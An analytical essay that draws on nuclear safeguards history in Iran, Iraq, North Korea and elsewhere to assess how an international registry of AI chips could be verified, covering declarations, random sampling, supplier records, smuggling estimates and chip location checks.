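Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain undiscovered. States that want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige usually gain by letting others know they have them, and a change of government often exposes old programmes. Both reasons are persuasive for finished weapons but weaker for an unfinished programme or a hidden stock of uranium, since a government that wants to keep the option of a bomb has no reason to advertise it. A new government may also know little of what its predecessor hid, as in Syria.

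States that were deterred from cheating leave even less evidence. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned such diversions but never attempted them. Inspections may have deterred other governments, or those governments may have preferred hidden plants or never wanted a bomb. The record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

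The choice of cases also affects the conclusions. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, looks at the four most prominent cases and finds that the IAEA detected violations only in North Korea. Findlay's longer list adds Egypt, as well as governments that reported themselves. The five countries compared here help explain how cheating works and how it comes to light, but they are too few and too unusual to be used to estimate a detection rate.

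### "Zero known major failures"

Baker nevertheless concludes that the strongest widely used system in each of three areas of nuclear verification (non-proliferation, American–Russian arms limits and test bans) has had "zero known major failures". For non-proliferation, that system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement combined with the Additional Protocol. Baker acknowledges that the protocol is "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued such a programme while applying it.

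One success is very weak evidence. Suppose a system has a chance *m* of missing each serious violation. The chance of catching all of *n* independent violations is

(1 − m)^n

If there is only one violation, a system that misses 95 per cent of violations still has a 5 per cent chance of catching it. By the usual 5 per cent statistical standard, one detection therefore rules out only miss rates above 95 per cent. Five detections out of five would rule out only miss rates above about 45 per cent.

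The protocol was also a mixed success in Iran, which applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. The protocol gave inspectors access to three undeclared sites, but at Varamin and Marivan they found only traces of a programme that had ended by the early 2000s.

Turquzabad is harder to reconcile with Baker's judgement. According to an IAEA account published two years after Baker wrote, Iran was still using the site for storage in 2018. Iran had been applying the protocol for about two years by then, yet inspectors went there only after Israel publicly named the site. Whether this was a major failure depends on what the containers held, which the agency has not been able to establish.

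Baker excludes what Iran did after it stopped applying the protocol, which is fair as a test of the inspection method. But Iran says it acquired the Fordow site for enrichment in 2007, after it had stopped applying the protocol the first time. A government deciding whether to rely on the system also has to consider that the other side can stop applying the protocol, the strongest part of the system.

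The United States accused Russia of developing an intermediate-range missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty. According to Baker, the accusation came about five years after development began but before Russia had gained a substantial advantage. The test-ban monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests, so detecting them is weak evidence that the network would catch a state trying to hide one.

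### The cost of relying on intelligence

If intelligence services find most hidden sites, their weaknesses become weaknesses of the inspection system. One is that governments choose what to share and when. Findlay writes that American and British specialists had visited more than ten sites in Libya before the end of 2003, but their governments had not told the IAEA, which learned of the visits only when Libya publicly gave up its programme that December.

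Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, adds that governments may reduce the quality of photographs before handing them over, which makes the images harder to authenticate. He also says that officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document with weapon calculations to the Associated Press in 2012 to support the case for stopping Iran's programme. The document might have been genuine, but the officials had a motive beyond informing inspectors.

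Intelligence can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government cited intelligence assessments that Saddam Hussein had restarted Iraq's nuclear programme, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. That March, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this. His statement, the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, described 218 inspections at 141 sites.

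Two of the claims concerned purchases. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could have been for centrifuges, but it said they were for rockets. It gave inspectors design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings. After checking these against interviews and visits, the agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The second claim was based on documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government and found that they were not authentic.

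The invasion began later that month. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Western intelligence had missed a real Iraqi programme before 1991 and reported one that did not exist in 2003. The rocket records also show that a state's own paperwork can help clear the state, provided inspectors can test the paperwork and governments are willing to accept the result.

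The error made it easier for an accused government to dismiss intelligence as partisan. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats began calling the IAEA's approach "intelligence-driven", and that Iran's ambassador said Western countries wanted to use it to enter the national security domain of developing states. This objection has some force when the agency relies on documents that only one government has seen, but it is much weaker when inspectors can test a tip with their own samples.

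### Detection without enforcement

In the five cases, how soon others found the cheating had little to do with whether they could stop it. Inspectors caught North Korea fastest after it filed its declaration, yet it is the only one of the five with nuclear weapons today. Iraq hid its programme for a decade but lost it because it had been defeated in a war.

Baker notes that no state is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT, but this is correct only because North Korea announced its withdrawal before it built them. As Carlson and colleagues recall, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada acknowledged as early as November 1945 that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression.

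The IAEA's Board can cut off technical assistance or suspend a state's membership rights. Findlay explains that the Board has tended to avoid these penalties because the state might retaliate by leaving the agency or the treaty, as North Korea did. The Board can instead report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure. The Council took no action against Syria, and for some years it did little about North Korea.

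Politics also affects whether the Board finds a state non-compliant. It made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt, although *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) argues that both effectively were. The quantities were small and both governments cooperated, which is a reasonable case for leniency. But South Korea was also an American ally that lobbied hard against being treated like Iran, and other governments could conclude that the penalty depends on a state's alliances.

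Leniency can encourage confession. When Libya gave up its programme, the Board found it in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", partly in the hope that others would follow Libya's example. In Iraq, however, the Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in 2007 without declaring the country back in compliance, and it did not lift the last weapons-related sanctions until December 2010. According to Findlay, there was no set procedure for closing a case, so a government thinking of admitting a violation could not know when the penalties would end.

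## How a compute registry would depend on what governments declare

In the nuclear cases, inspectors could check what a government declared far more easily than they could find what it left out. A compute registry, which records the number, owners and locations of AI chips, would start with the same weakness because governments would supply most of the first entries.

As of July 2026, an international compute registry was still only a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a registry of chip locations. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, mentions existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China under which AI developers report on what their systems can do. Those rules cover companies reporting on their own systems, whereas a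 registry would have governments declare how many chips their countries hold and let other governments check the count.

### Why count chips

Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train the most capable AI models. Governments can count and withhold these chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

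Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to house AI chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, so a list of large data centres could miss a group of small ones used together. In their simplest scheme, governments report where the chips are and keep the record up to date, and inspectors check a random sample.

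### What governments would file

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a draft treaty with deadlines. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would receive declarations and coordinate inspections.

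The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would also require filings for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach that limit on operations.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared facilities, and file a register of the chips. The register must give their location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers "where available". The government must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips. The technical body must approve each move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the body certifies its destruction.

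Other governments would have to rely on the declaring government's word at several points.

| Step | What the government tells the others | What a false entry could gain | What a missing entry could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | It has looked everywhere, including in its own agencies | A cluster passes as too small to count | A whole site stays unmonitored |
| Register | The location, type and number of chips | A site appears less powerful than it is | Hidden compute never enters the opening stock |
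| Transfer | Where chips are going and when | Chips leave for a place that never receives them | The register shows chips that have gone |
| Disposal | Which chips have been destroyed | Working chips leave the books | Nothing, as the chips still count as working |
| Use | What the chips have been computing | A banned training run passes as permitted work | A banned run does not appear at all |

The draft provides checks on most false entries. Inspectors must supervise destruction, and they may watch transfers, visit declared sites and accompany the national authorities during the search. But they would have much less evidence to work from if a government steered the search away from a site.

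Scher and colleagues recognise that a search for chips has to deal with both companies that hide chips from their government and governments that hide chips from everyone else. National nuclear accounting has the same division between detecting theft and detecting cheating by the state. Laws that require owners to report their chips help with the first problem. The draft's appendix also rates mandatory reporting as "very useful" for international verification, but this is true only if the government passes on what it learns or outsiders can test what it says.

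Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, which makes them less of a problem than existing chips. Most existing chips would enter the registry through declarations, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they will monitor only the computing power that its owners choose to show. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total, so hidden old chips would still matter even if new production soon dwarfed the existing stock.

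The timetable could give a cheating government an excuse for omissions. The register is due after 120 days, but the search for clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents is expected to take up to two years, according to the draft's appendix, so even an honest government could file an incomplete register on time. South Africa's initial report also contained mistakes, and inspectors could tell they were innocent because the government opened its records. Smuggling makes honest mistakes more likely. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, and other governments would find it hard to tell ignorance from concealment.

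### Laboratories, armed forces and companies under orders

The draft requires chips to be declared whoever owns them, and gives "every supercomputer" as an example. State laboratories would have to declare their machines, as cloud companies would. A government suspected of cheating would then be compiling the register of its own chips, much as the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran reported on its own laboratories.

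Military and intelligence data centres would also have to appear in the register, but at sensitive sites the technical body could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues include this exception because armed forces and intelligence agencies might otherwise reject monitoring altogether, though they say the body must still verify that these sites are not doing banned work. However, much of the evidence that a site is sensitive would have to come from the government that benefits from the lighter inspection. Syria called al-Kibar a military site when it refused to let inspectors return, and the draft would give some legal basis to a milder version of that argument.

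Strict inspection could also discourage states from declaring their chips. If the technical body cannot establish what declared chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. A defence ministry with a secret AI project might therefore leave its chips out of the register rather than risk losing the use of them.

Private companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. A company that reports honestly to its government creates a second set of figures, which may contradict the national register. This check fails if the company acts under government orders, because its report and the register will then leave out the same building. Employees might still disclose the omission, and the draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prohibited it.

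A company may also have chips in another country. The draft makes each government responsible for chips on its own territory, so those chips would appear only in the host government's register. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent computing power abroad to get around checks that depend on location. Two honest governments could compare the company's records with the host's register, but if the host is helping to hide a project, its register may have no entry to compare.

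### What a random check can find

Suppose a state registers 10,000 racks (cabinets that hold servers), and 100 of them do not contain the declared chips. Inspectors open randomly chosen racks and compare the contents with the register.

Let N be the number of racks on the register, d the number with false entries and n the number that inspectors open. Each false rack has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying closed. The chance of missing all of them, β, is therefore about

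β ≈ (1 − n/N)^d

which gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing every false rack, they must open

n ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295 racks

So if they open about 3 per cent of the racks, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Smaller falsehoods take much more work to find. The last column of the table shows how long the missing chips would need to reach the banned level of training if the state ran them together somewhere else. These times are based on 32 H100s per rack and the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use.

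| False racks | Racks to open | Missing chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 32,000 | 9 hours |
| 100 | 295 | 3,200 | 4 days |
| 10 | 2,589 | 320 | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 9,500 | 32 | 1 year |

Sampling works well against large frauds, but even ten racks' worth of chips could complete a banned run in just over a month. Inspectors would have to open a quarter of the racks to be reasonably sure of noticing that those chips were missing.

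Now suppose the state has another 500 racks that it did not declare. Inspectors could open all 10,000 racks on the register without finding any of the undeclared ones, because the register lists only what the state declared. Sampling from the register can therefore test whether its entries are correct, but not whether it is complete. At 32 chips each, the undeclared racks would contain 16,000 chips, enough to reach the banned level in about 18 hours.

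The calculation also assumes that the state cannot predict which racks inspectors will open and cannot refill an empty rack before they open it. Baker suggests that inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator might claim that a missing chip had just been shipped elsewhere, so rules could require sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

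Baker treats the search for undeclared chips as a separate task. Inspectors could find unlisted racks at a declared data centre by counting the chips in the server rooms, checking rooms that supposedly contain none, and comparing the building with its plans. To find racks kept elsewhere, they would need outside information or a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspect site at another party's request.

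### How chips differ from nuclear material

In some ways a chip is easier to account for than plutonium, because it is a separate object and can carry a serial number. The register should match the inspectors' count exactly, as a reactor's books should for whole fuel assemblies. A state could not explain away a small loss as measurement error.

A serial number is useful only if it stays with the right chip. A chip could identify itself electronically using a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make another device pass as that chip, and they doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state.

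Chips also retain much less evidence of their past. The plutonium at Yongbyon contained americium that showed when North Korea had purified it, but a chip has no isotopic record of what it has computed. Baker finds no obvious AI counterpart to environmental sampling. If a state emptied an undeclared data centre before inspectors arrived, they could not take swipe samples to find out what had been computed there. They might still recognise the power supply and cooling equipment, but these would not show which chips had been there or what they had done.

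AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock loses value much faster than hidden plutonium, which helps inspectors. But rapid replacement also gives them more deliveries and disposals to check, and the number of chips that matters can fall. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kg because the physics of a bomb does not change. For AI, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do next year what would take 3,000 today.

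To slow this trend, the draft restricts research into better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checking such rules through monitored chips could miss violations, because a state could develop new methods in a secret data centre and use them there. Hidden compute could therefore become more dangerous even if the state never added to it.

Chips also have many lawful uses. The draft would let owners keep running existing AI models, and the same hardware can serve medicine, science and industry. Weapons-grade uranium in a country that has declared none is alarming wherever inspectors find it, whereas a registered hall of AI chips is normal. Inspectors therefore also need to know what the chips have been doing.

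### Testing an account of past computing

Under the draft, each government must report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts, including runs by companies under its jurisdiction. Operators of declared data centres may also have to state what their chips are doing. If an operator says that its chips spent the past three months answering users' questions, inspectors could test that statement using a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of every job, inspectors verify as many jobs as they can, and the operator must show that the remaining chip time is too little for a banned training run.

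At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has

1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million chip-hours

in three months. A banned run would use about 13 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to verify at least 87 per cent of the chip time to rule one out. With 10,000 chips, they would have to verify almost 99 per cent. The larger the data centre, the smaller the gap in its records that inspectors can tolerate.

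A dishonest operator could overstate how long permitted jobs took, much as Iran reported false losses to hide its use of uranium. Inspectors could rerun some of the jobs and check the results and times against those declared. To do this without exposing secrets, they would need a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record that the operator could not easily change. Equipment would capture all data entering and leaving a data centre and store a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. If inspectors later questioned the operator's account, the operator would have to show that the declared jobs matched the stored codes. This could expose a false account of work at a declared site, but the proposal does not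 cover undeclared computing hardware.

Inspectors could also use power readings to check a claim that chips were idle, as electricity records helped them check the stoppages at South Africa's enrichment plant. Power readings are less useful for showing what busy chips were doing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that add-on power meters and network monitors cannot reveal the computation itself. The finished model might also provide evidence. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data a model was trained on, but according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, these are not ready for use.

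Inspectors would have the most trouble verifying work done before monitoring began, because they would rely on the operator's own logs, electricity bills and the memories of staff. South Africa's old records were convincing partly because laboratories could date the paper and ink. Computer logs can't be dated this way, and staff could rewrite them unless someone outside the operator's control kept a copy.

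The draft allows people to keep using models trained before the agreement, even those above the new limit, so a government that secretly trained a banned model later could claim that it was older. Americium builds up in plutonium and can expose a false date, but the model's files would contain no equivalent.

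## Checking a national registry against records the state does not keep

To find chips that a government left out of its registry, inspectors need a count that does not rely on the government's declaration. Such a count is possible for most AI chips because a handful of companies make them and keep their own sales records.

### The suppliers' records

AI chip production is split among companies in different countries, so a large order leaves traces in the books of several of them. A lithography machine uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the pattern of an advanced chip onto a silicon wafer. One factory turns the wafer into processors, another makes stacks of fast "high-bandwidth memory", and a packaging plant joins the two. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the processors and dominates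 the packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the memory.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls goods that have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and tracking it from owner to owner, with random audits.

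Inspectors could use the suppliers' figures to test a country's registry:

unexplained chips = production + imports − exports − verified retirements − declared stock

This looks like the formula for material unaccounted for (MUF), but it can catch an omission that MUF would miss. Suppose a country makes no AI chips of its own. Foreign suppliers have delivered 1 million to it, none has left or been scrapped, and the government declares 900,000. Then

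0 + 1,000,000 − 0 − 0 − 900,000 = 100,000

The government could have trimmed its own import records to 900,000, and inspectors who relied on them would then have found no discrepancy. The method works only to the extent that someone outside the government holds the figures used to check the registry.

| Figure | Who holds it besides the government | How a cheating state could distort it |
|---|---|---|
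| Production | Chip designers, factories and memory makers, which may be the state's own | Understate the output of its factories |
| Imports | Foreign sellers, shippers and customs services | Buy through front companies or smugglers |
| Exports | Foreign buyers and their customs services | Invent a sale |
| Verified retirements | Inspectors who watched the destruction | Claim that chips were scrapped before inspections began |
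| Declared stock | Nobody, until inspectors count it | Leave chips out, which raises the unexplained total |

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three would send inspectors to the factories.

### What the public estimates leave over

For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out. Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them:

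20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Of the remainder, 1.12 million chips are attributed to China but not to named owners. Another 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

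The limit may not hold, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A cheating government could order a known owner to move its chips to a secret site. China, for example, could use the 1.12 million chips already attributed to it before it needed any whose owners are unknown.

The figures come from *AI Chip Owners*, a database run by the research group Epoch AI, and are in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Google's TPUv7, one of its newer processors, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Inspectors comparing serial numbers would have to count each model separately and then convert the results. Otherwise, a state could declare an old chip in place of a new one and still match the total number of chips.

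An error of 1 per cent in the world total is

20.2 million × 0.01 ≈ 200,000 H100-equivalents

or enough for two clusters of 100,000. At the chip speed used earlier, either cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about three hours.

The real uncertainty is much larger than 1 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for particular chips and periods, most of which span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent of the total. The database had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had failed to subtract them from the "Other" category. This honest mistake was as large as ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

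Much of this uncertainty would disappear if suppliers had to disclose their sales records. Nvidia knows how many chips it shipped, but chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so researchers estimate them from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue, divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, and puts most of the rest in "Other".

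A chip seller may not know where its chips ended up, because it often sells to companies that assemble servers for someone else. The public data also sort chips by owner, not by country. If an American company's chips are in Malaysia, they belong in Malaysia's registry.

The 20.2 million figure is also ageing, as it matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025. The main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in quarterly sales at about 2.5-fold a year. If growth continued at that rate, suppliers shipped another 22 million or so in the first nine months of 2026, and a 1 per cent error in the total would now be about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

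### Chips sold before the count began

Any reconciliation needs a starting date, and chips sold before it are harder to trace. Epoch AI's sales records go back to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers.

Rapid sales growth limits the problem posed by older chips. If sales had always grown 2.5-fold a year, chips from before 2024 would make up about 16 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, or some 3 million H100-equivalents. The true share is probably smaller, because sales grew faster than that in 2023. But a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only a thirtieth of those 3 million.

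Scrapped chips are the main difficulty with the older stock. Epoch AI does not deduct them and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. The draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which would stop false claims about chips scrapped under the treaty but not about chips a company shredded two years before it existed. An honest government might have no proof that those chips were destroyed, and a dishonest one could claim that chips it had moved to a bunker had been shredded too. Inspectors should therefore expect some unexplained old chips in every country, just as inspectors found errors in South Africa's first inventory.

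### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false reports and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each is thought to sell, which gives about 700,000.

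This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide. The first method depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers assume this is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but concede that they cannot tell from the evidence whether it is closer to 10 per cent or 80. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty estimating how many cheats go undetected.

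The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for the same year, but it used part of the CNAS model, so the two estimates are not independent.

Smuggling could make a false registry appear correct. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents attributed to China seem to cover only legal imports and domestic production. If the Chinese government declared that number, its registry would match the suppliers' records but omit 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The shortfall would appear in the countries where the suppliers believed they had delivered the chips.

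Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provides an example. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 unexplained

Epoch AI estimates that the missing processors amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, although under its model it is possible that none of them went to China. The subtraction shows that chips are missing from where the supplier expected them, but not where they are or whether any government knew.

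Finding the owner can be just as hard. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque, with possible ties to China. The group's search for diverted chips covered six months of government records and counted only chips named in them, so it almost certainly found too few.

In the largest prosecution, American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million arrived there. If the allegations are true, people inside a supplier were helping the smugglers, and the supplier's sales records named a false customer. Cases that have ended in an admission are much smaller. For example, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covered 1,776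 H100s.

Trade statistics offer another check, because two countries record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs services can classify goods differently, so a gap does not prove smuggling.

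Here the more complete record came from China, the importing country. Selling these chips is legal there, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. A government that had promised to declare all its chips would have a strong reason to alter its customs statistics or stop publishing them. Inspectors would then depend on the transit countries, which in this case recorded very little. Only two of the eight proposals include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

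### Chips a country makes for itself

Suppliers' records lose most of their value when the supplier answers to the government under suspicion. Huawei designs its Ascend processors in China, where SMIC, another Chinese company, makes them. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Official Nvidia exports had paused after the United States tightened its controls.

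China's production is still small by world standards. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

Huawei's output is large enough to matter for verification. If Huawei kept up its late-2025 pace, it would ship about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If its sales grew as fast as worldwide sales, it would ship about 970,000. Both figures are extrapolations, because Huawei does not publish exact sales. A government that left a fifth of this output out of its registry would have between 100,000 and 200,000 undeclared H100-equivalents from that year.

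If the designer, the factory and the packaging plant all omitted the same chips, the reconciliation would not reveal them. Recorded production and declared stock would fall by the same amount, so the number of unexplained chips would stay at zero. The accounting would fail for the same reason it fails when a government controls both a nuclear plant and the office that checks its books.

Outsiders could still put a ceiling on production. Foreign companies know which lithography machines and how much memory they have sold to China, and the number of machines limits the number of wafers a factory can process. The IAEA used similar reasoning when it rebuilt the output of South Africa's enrichment plant. But a ceiling is a loose test, because many chips on a wafer do not work. The number that leave the factory is

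working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

where the yield is the share that pass inspection. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each, and 40 per cent of them work. It has made 240,000 chips. If it reports a yield of 30 per cent, it declares 180,000 and keeps 60,000. Iran used the same trick when it reported as processing losses uranium that it was using in secret. To catch it, inspectors would have to be inside the factory, testing chips themselves and watching the rejects being destroyed.

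Inspectors would at least know which factories to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips, because such plants are too large and complex. They would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The rule is reasonable in principle, but China would have to open to inspectors, or close, plants it built to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. As Chinese companies learn to make more of their own machines and memory, the foreign records will also cover less of what goes into a chip.

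China would have a similar complaint about the United States. Five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia is American too. Google designs its own processors and is by far their largest owner, holding the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s. TSMC's records offer a check from outside the United States, but Taiwan depends on American protection, so Chinese officials might not regard it as neutral.

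Governments may have better figures than the public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made its own estimate and hoped that the American government secretly maintains a credible one. Even if it does, other members of an agreement would have to take that figure on trust, as members of the IAEA's Board had to with some of the intelligence about Syria.

### Chips that report their own location

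A chip could also help to show where it is. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places send a message to the chip and time its reply. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, so the server can tell which chip has answered. No signal travels faster than light, which means that a quick reply puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

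Light covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within

300 km × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

In practice the chip is probably closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to respond. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, could not answer in less than 30 milliseconds. Its owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Relaying messages through a device in Singapore would not help, because they would still have to go to Beijing to be signed.

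This works well for detecting smuggling. If the processors Megaspeed imported had carried such a system, Nvidia could have checked remotely which of them were still in South-East Asia. It is much less useful for telling one building from another. A timing error of one millisecond can put the location off by up to 150 km, so a chip could move from a declared data centre to a secret one across town without clearly changing its response time. The servers must also be close to the chips and under the inspectors' control, which in a country as large as China means placing trusted equipment inside its borders.

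This method is also vulnerable to theft of the secret key. An owner who stole the key could leave a small device at the declared address to respond in the chip's place, then move the chip anywhere. Older chips could report through a second processor fitted beside them, but someone would have to make sure it stayed attached.

A government with physical control of its chips has plenty of time to try to extract their keys. It can open some in a laboratory, learn from its failures and report the damaged ones as broken. Hiding 100,000 chips this way would be impractical if each key took weeks to extract. But if engineers found a flaw common to the whole model, they might extract every key quickly, and the chips' replies would look normal. If the chips were made domestically, the government could skip extraction by ordering the manufacturer to keep copies of the keys.

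Researchers have proposed enclosures that destroy a chip when someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. An enclosure makes tampering riskier, but inspectors would still need to check a random sample to confirm that the seals were intact and that the chip inside was the one that had been responding.

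Inspectors would also need a rule for chips that do not reply. Such a chip may be broken, switched off or on its way to a secret site, and a large data centre will always have some machines out of service. If inspectors could demand to see any of these chips within days, the state would have to produce it or explain its absence. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for new hardware. Signals from the chips could then reduce the number of visits between counts, but they could not replace visits in a country whose government might be cheating, and they would not reveal a chip that had never been registered.

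## Finding data centres that no government has declared

Inspectors looking for unregistered chips would have to find the buildings that house them. A large AI data centre uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, which is hard to hide. Several methods could reveal such a site, and some need much more cooperation from the suspected government than others.

| Method | What it can detect | Whose consent it needs |
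|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, generators and substations | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same things in finer detail | The government that controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies | The power company and usually its government |
| Permits and purchases | Planned buildings and orders for equipment | Whoever holds the records, sometimes abroad |
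| Intelligence | Plans, orders and communications | Nobody's, but the collecting government decides what to share |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | The witness's |
| Challenge inspections | The chips themselves | In practice, the accused government's |

### What satellites can recognise

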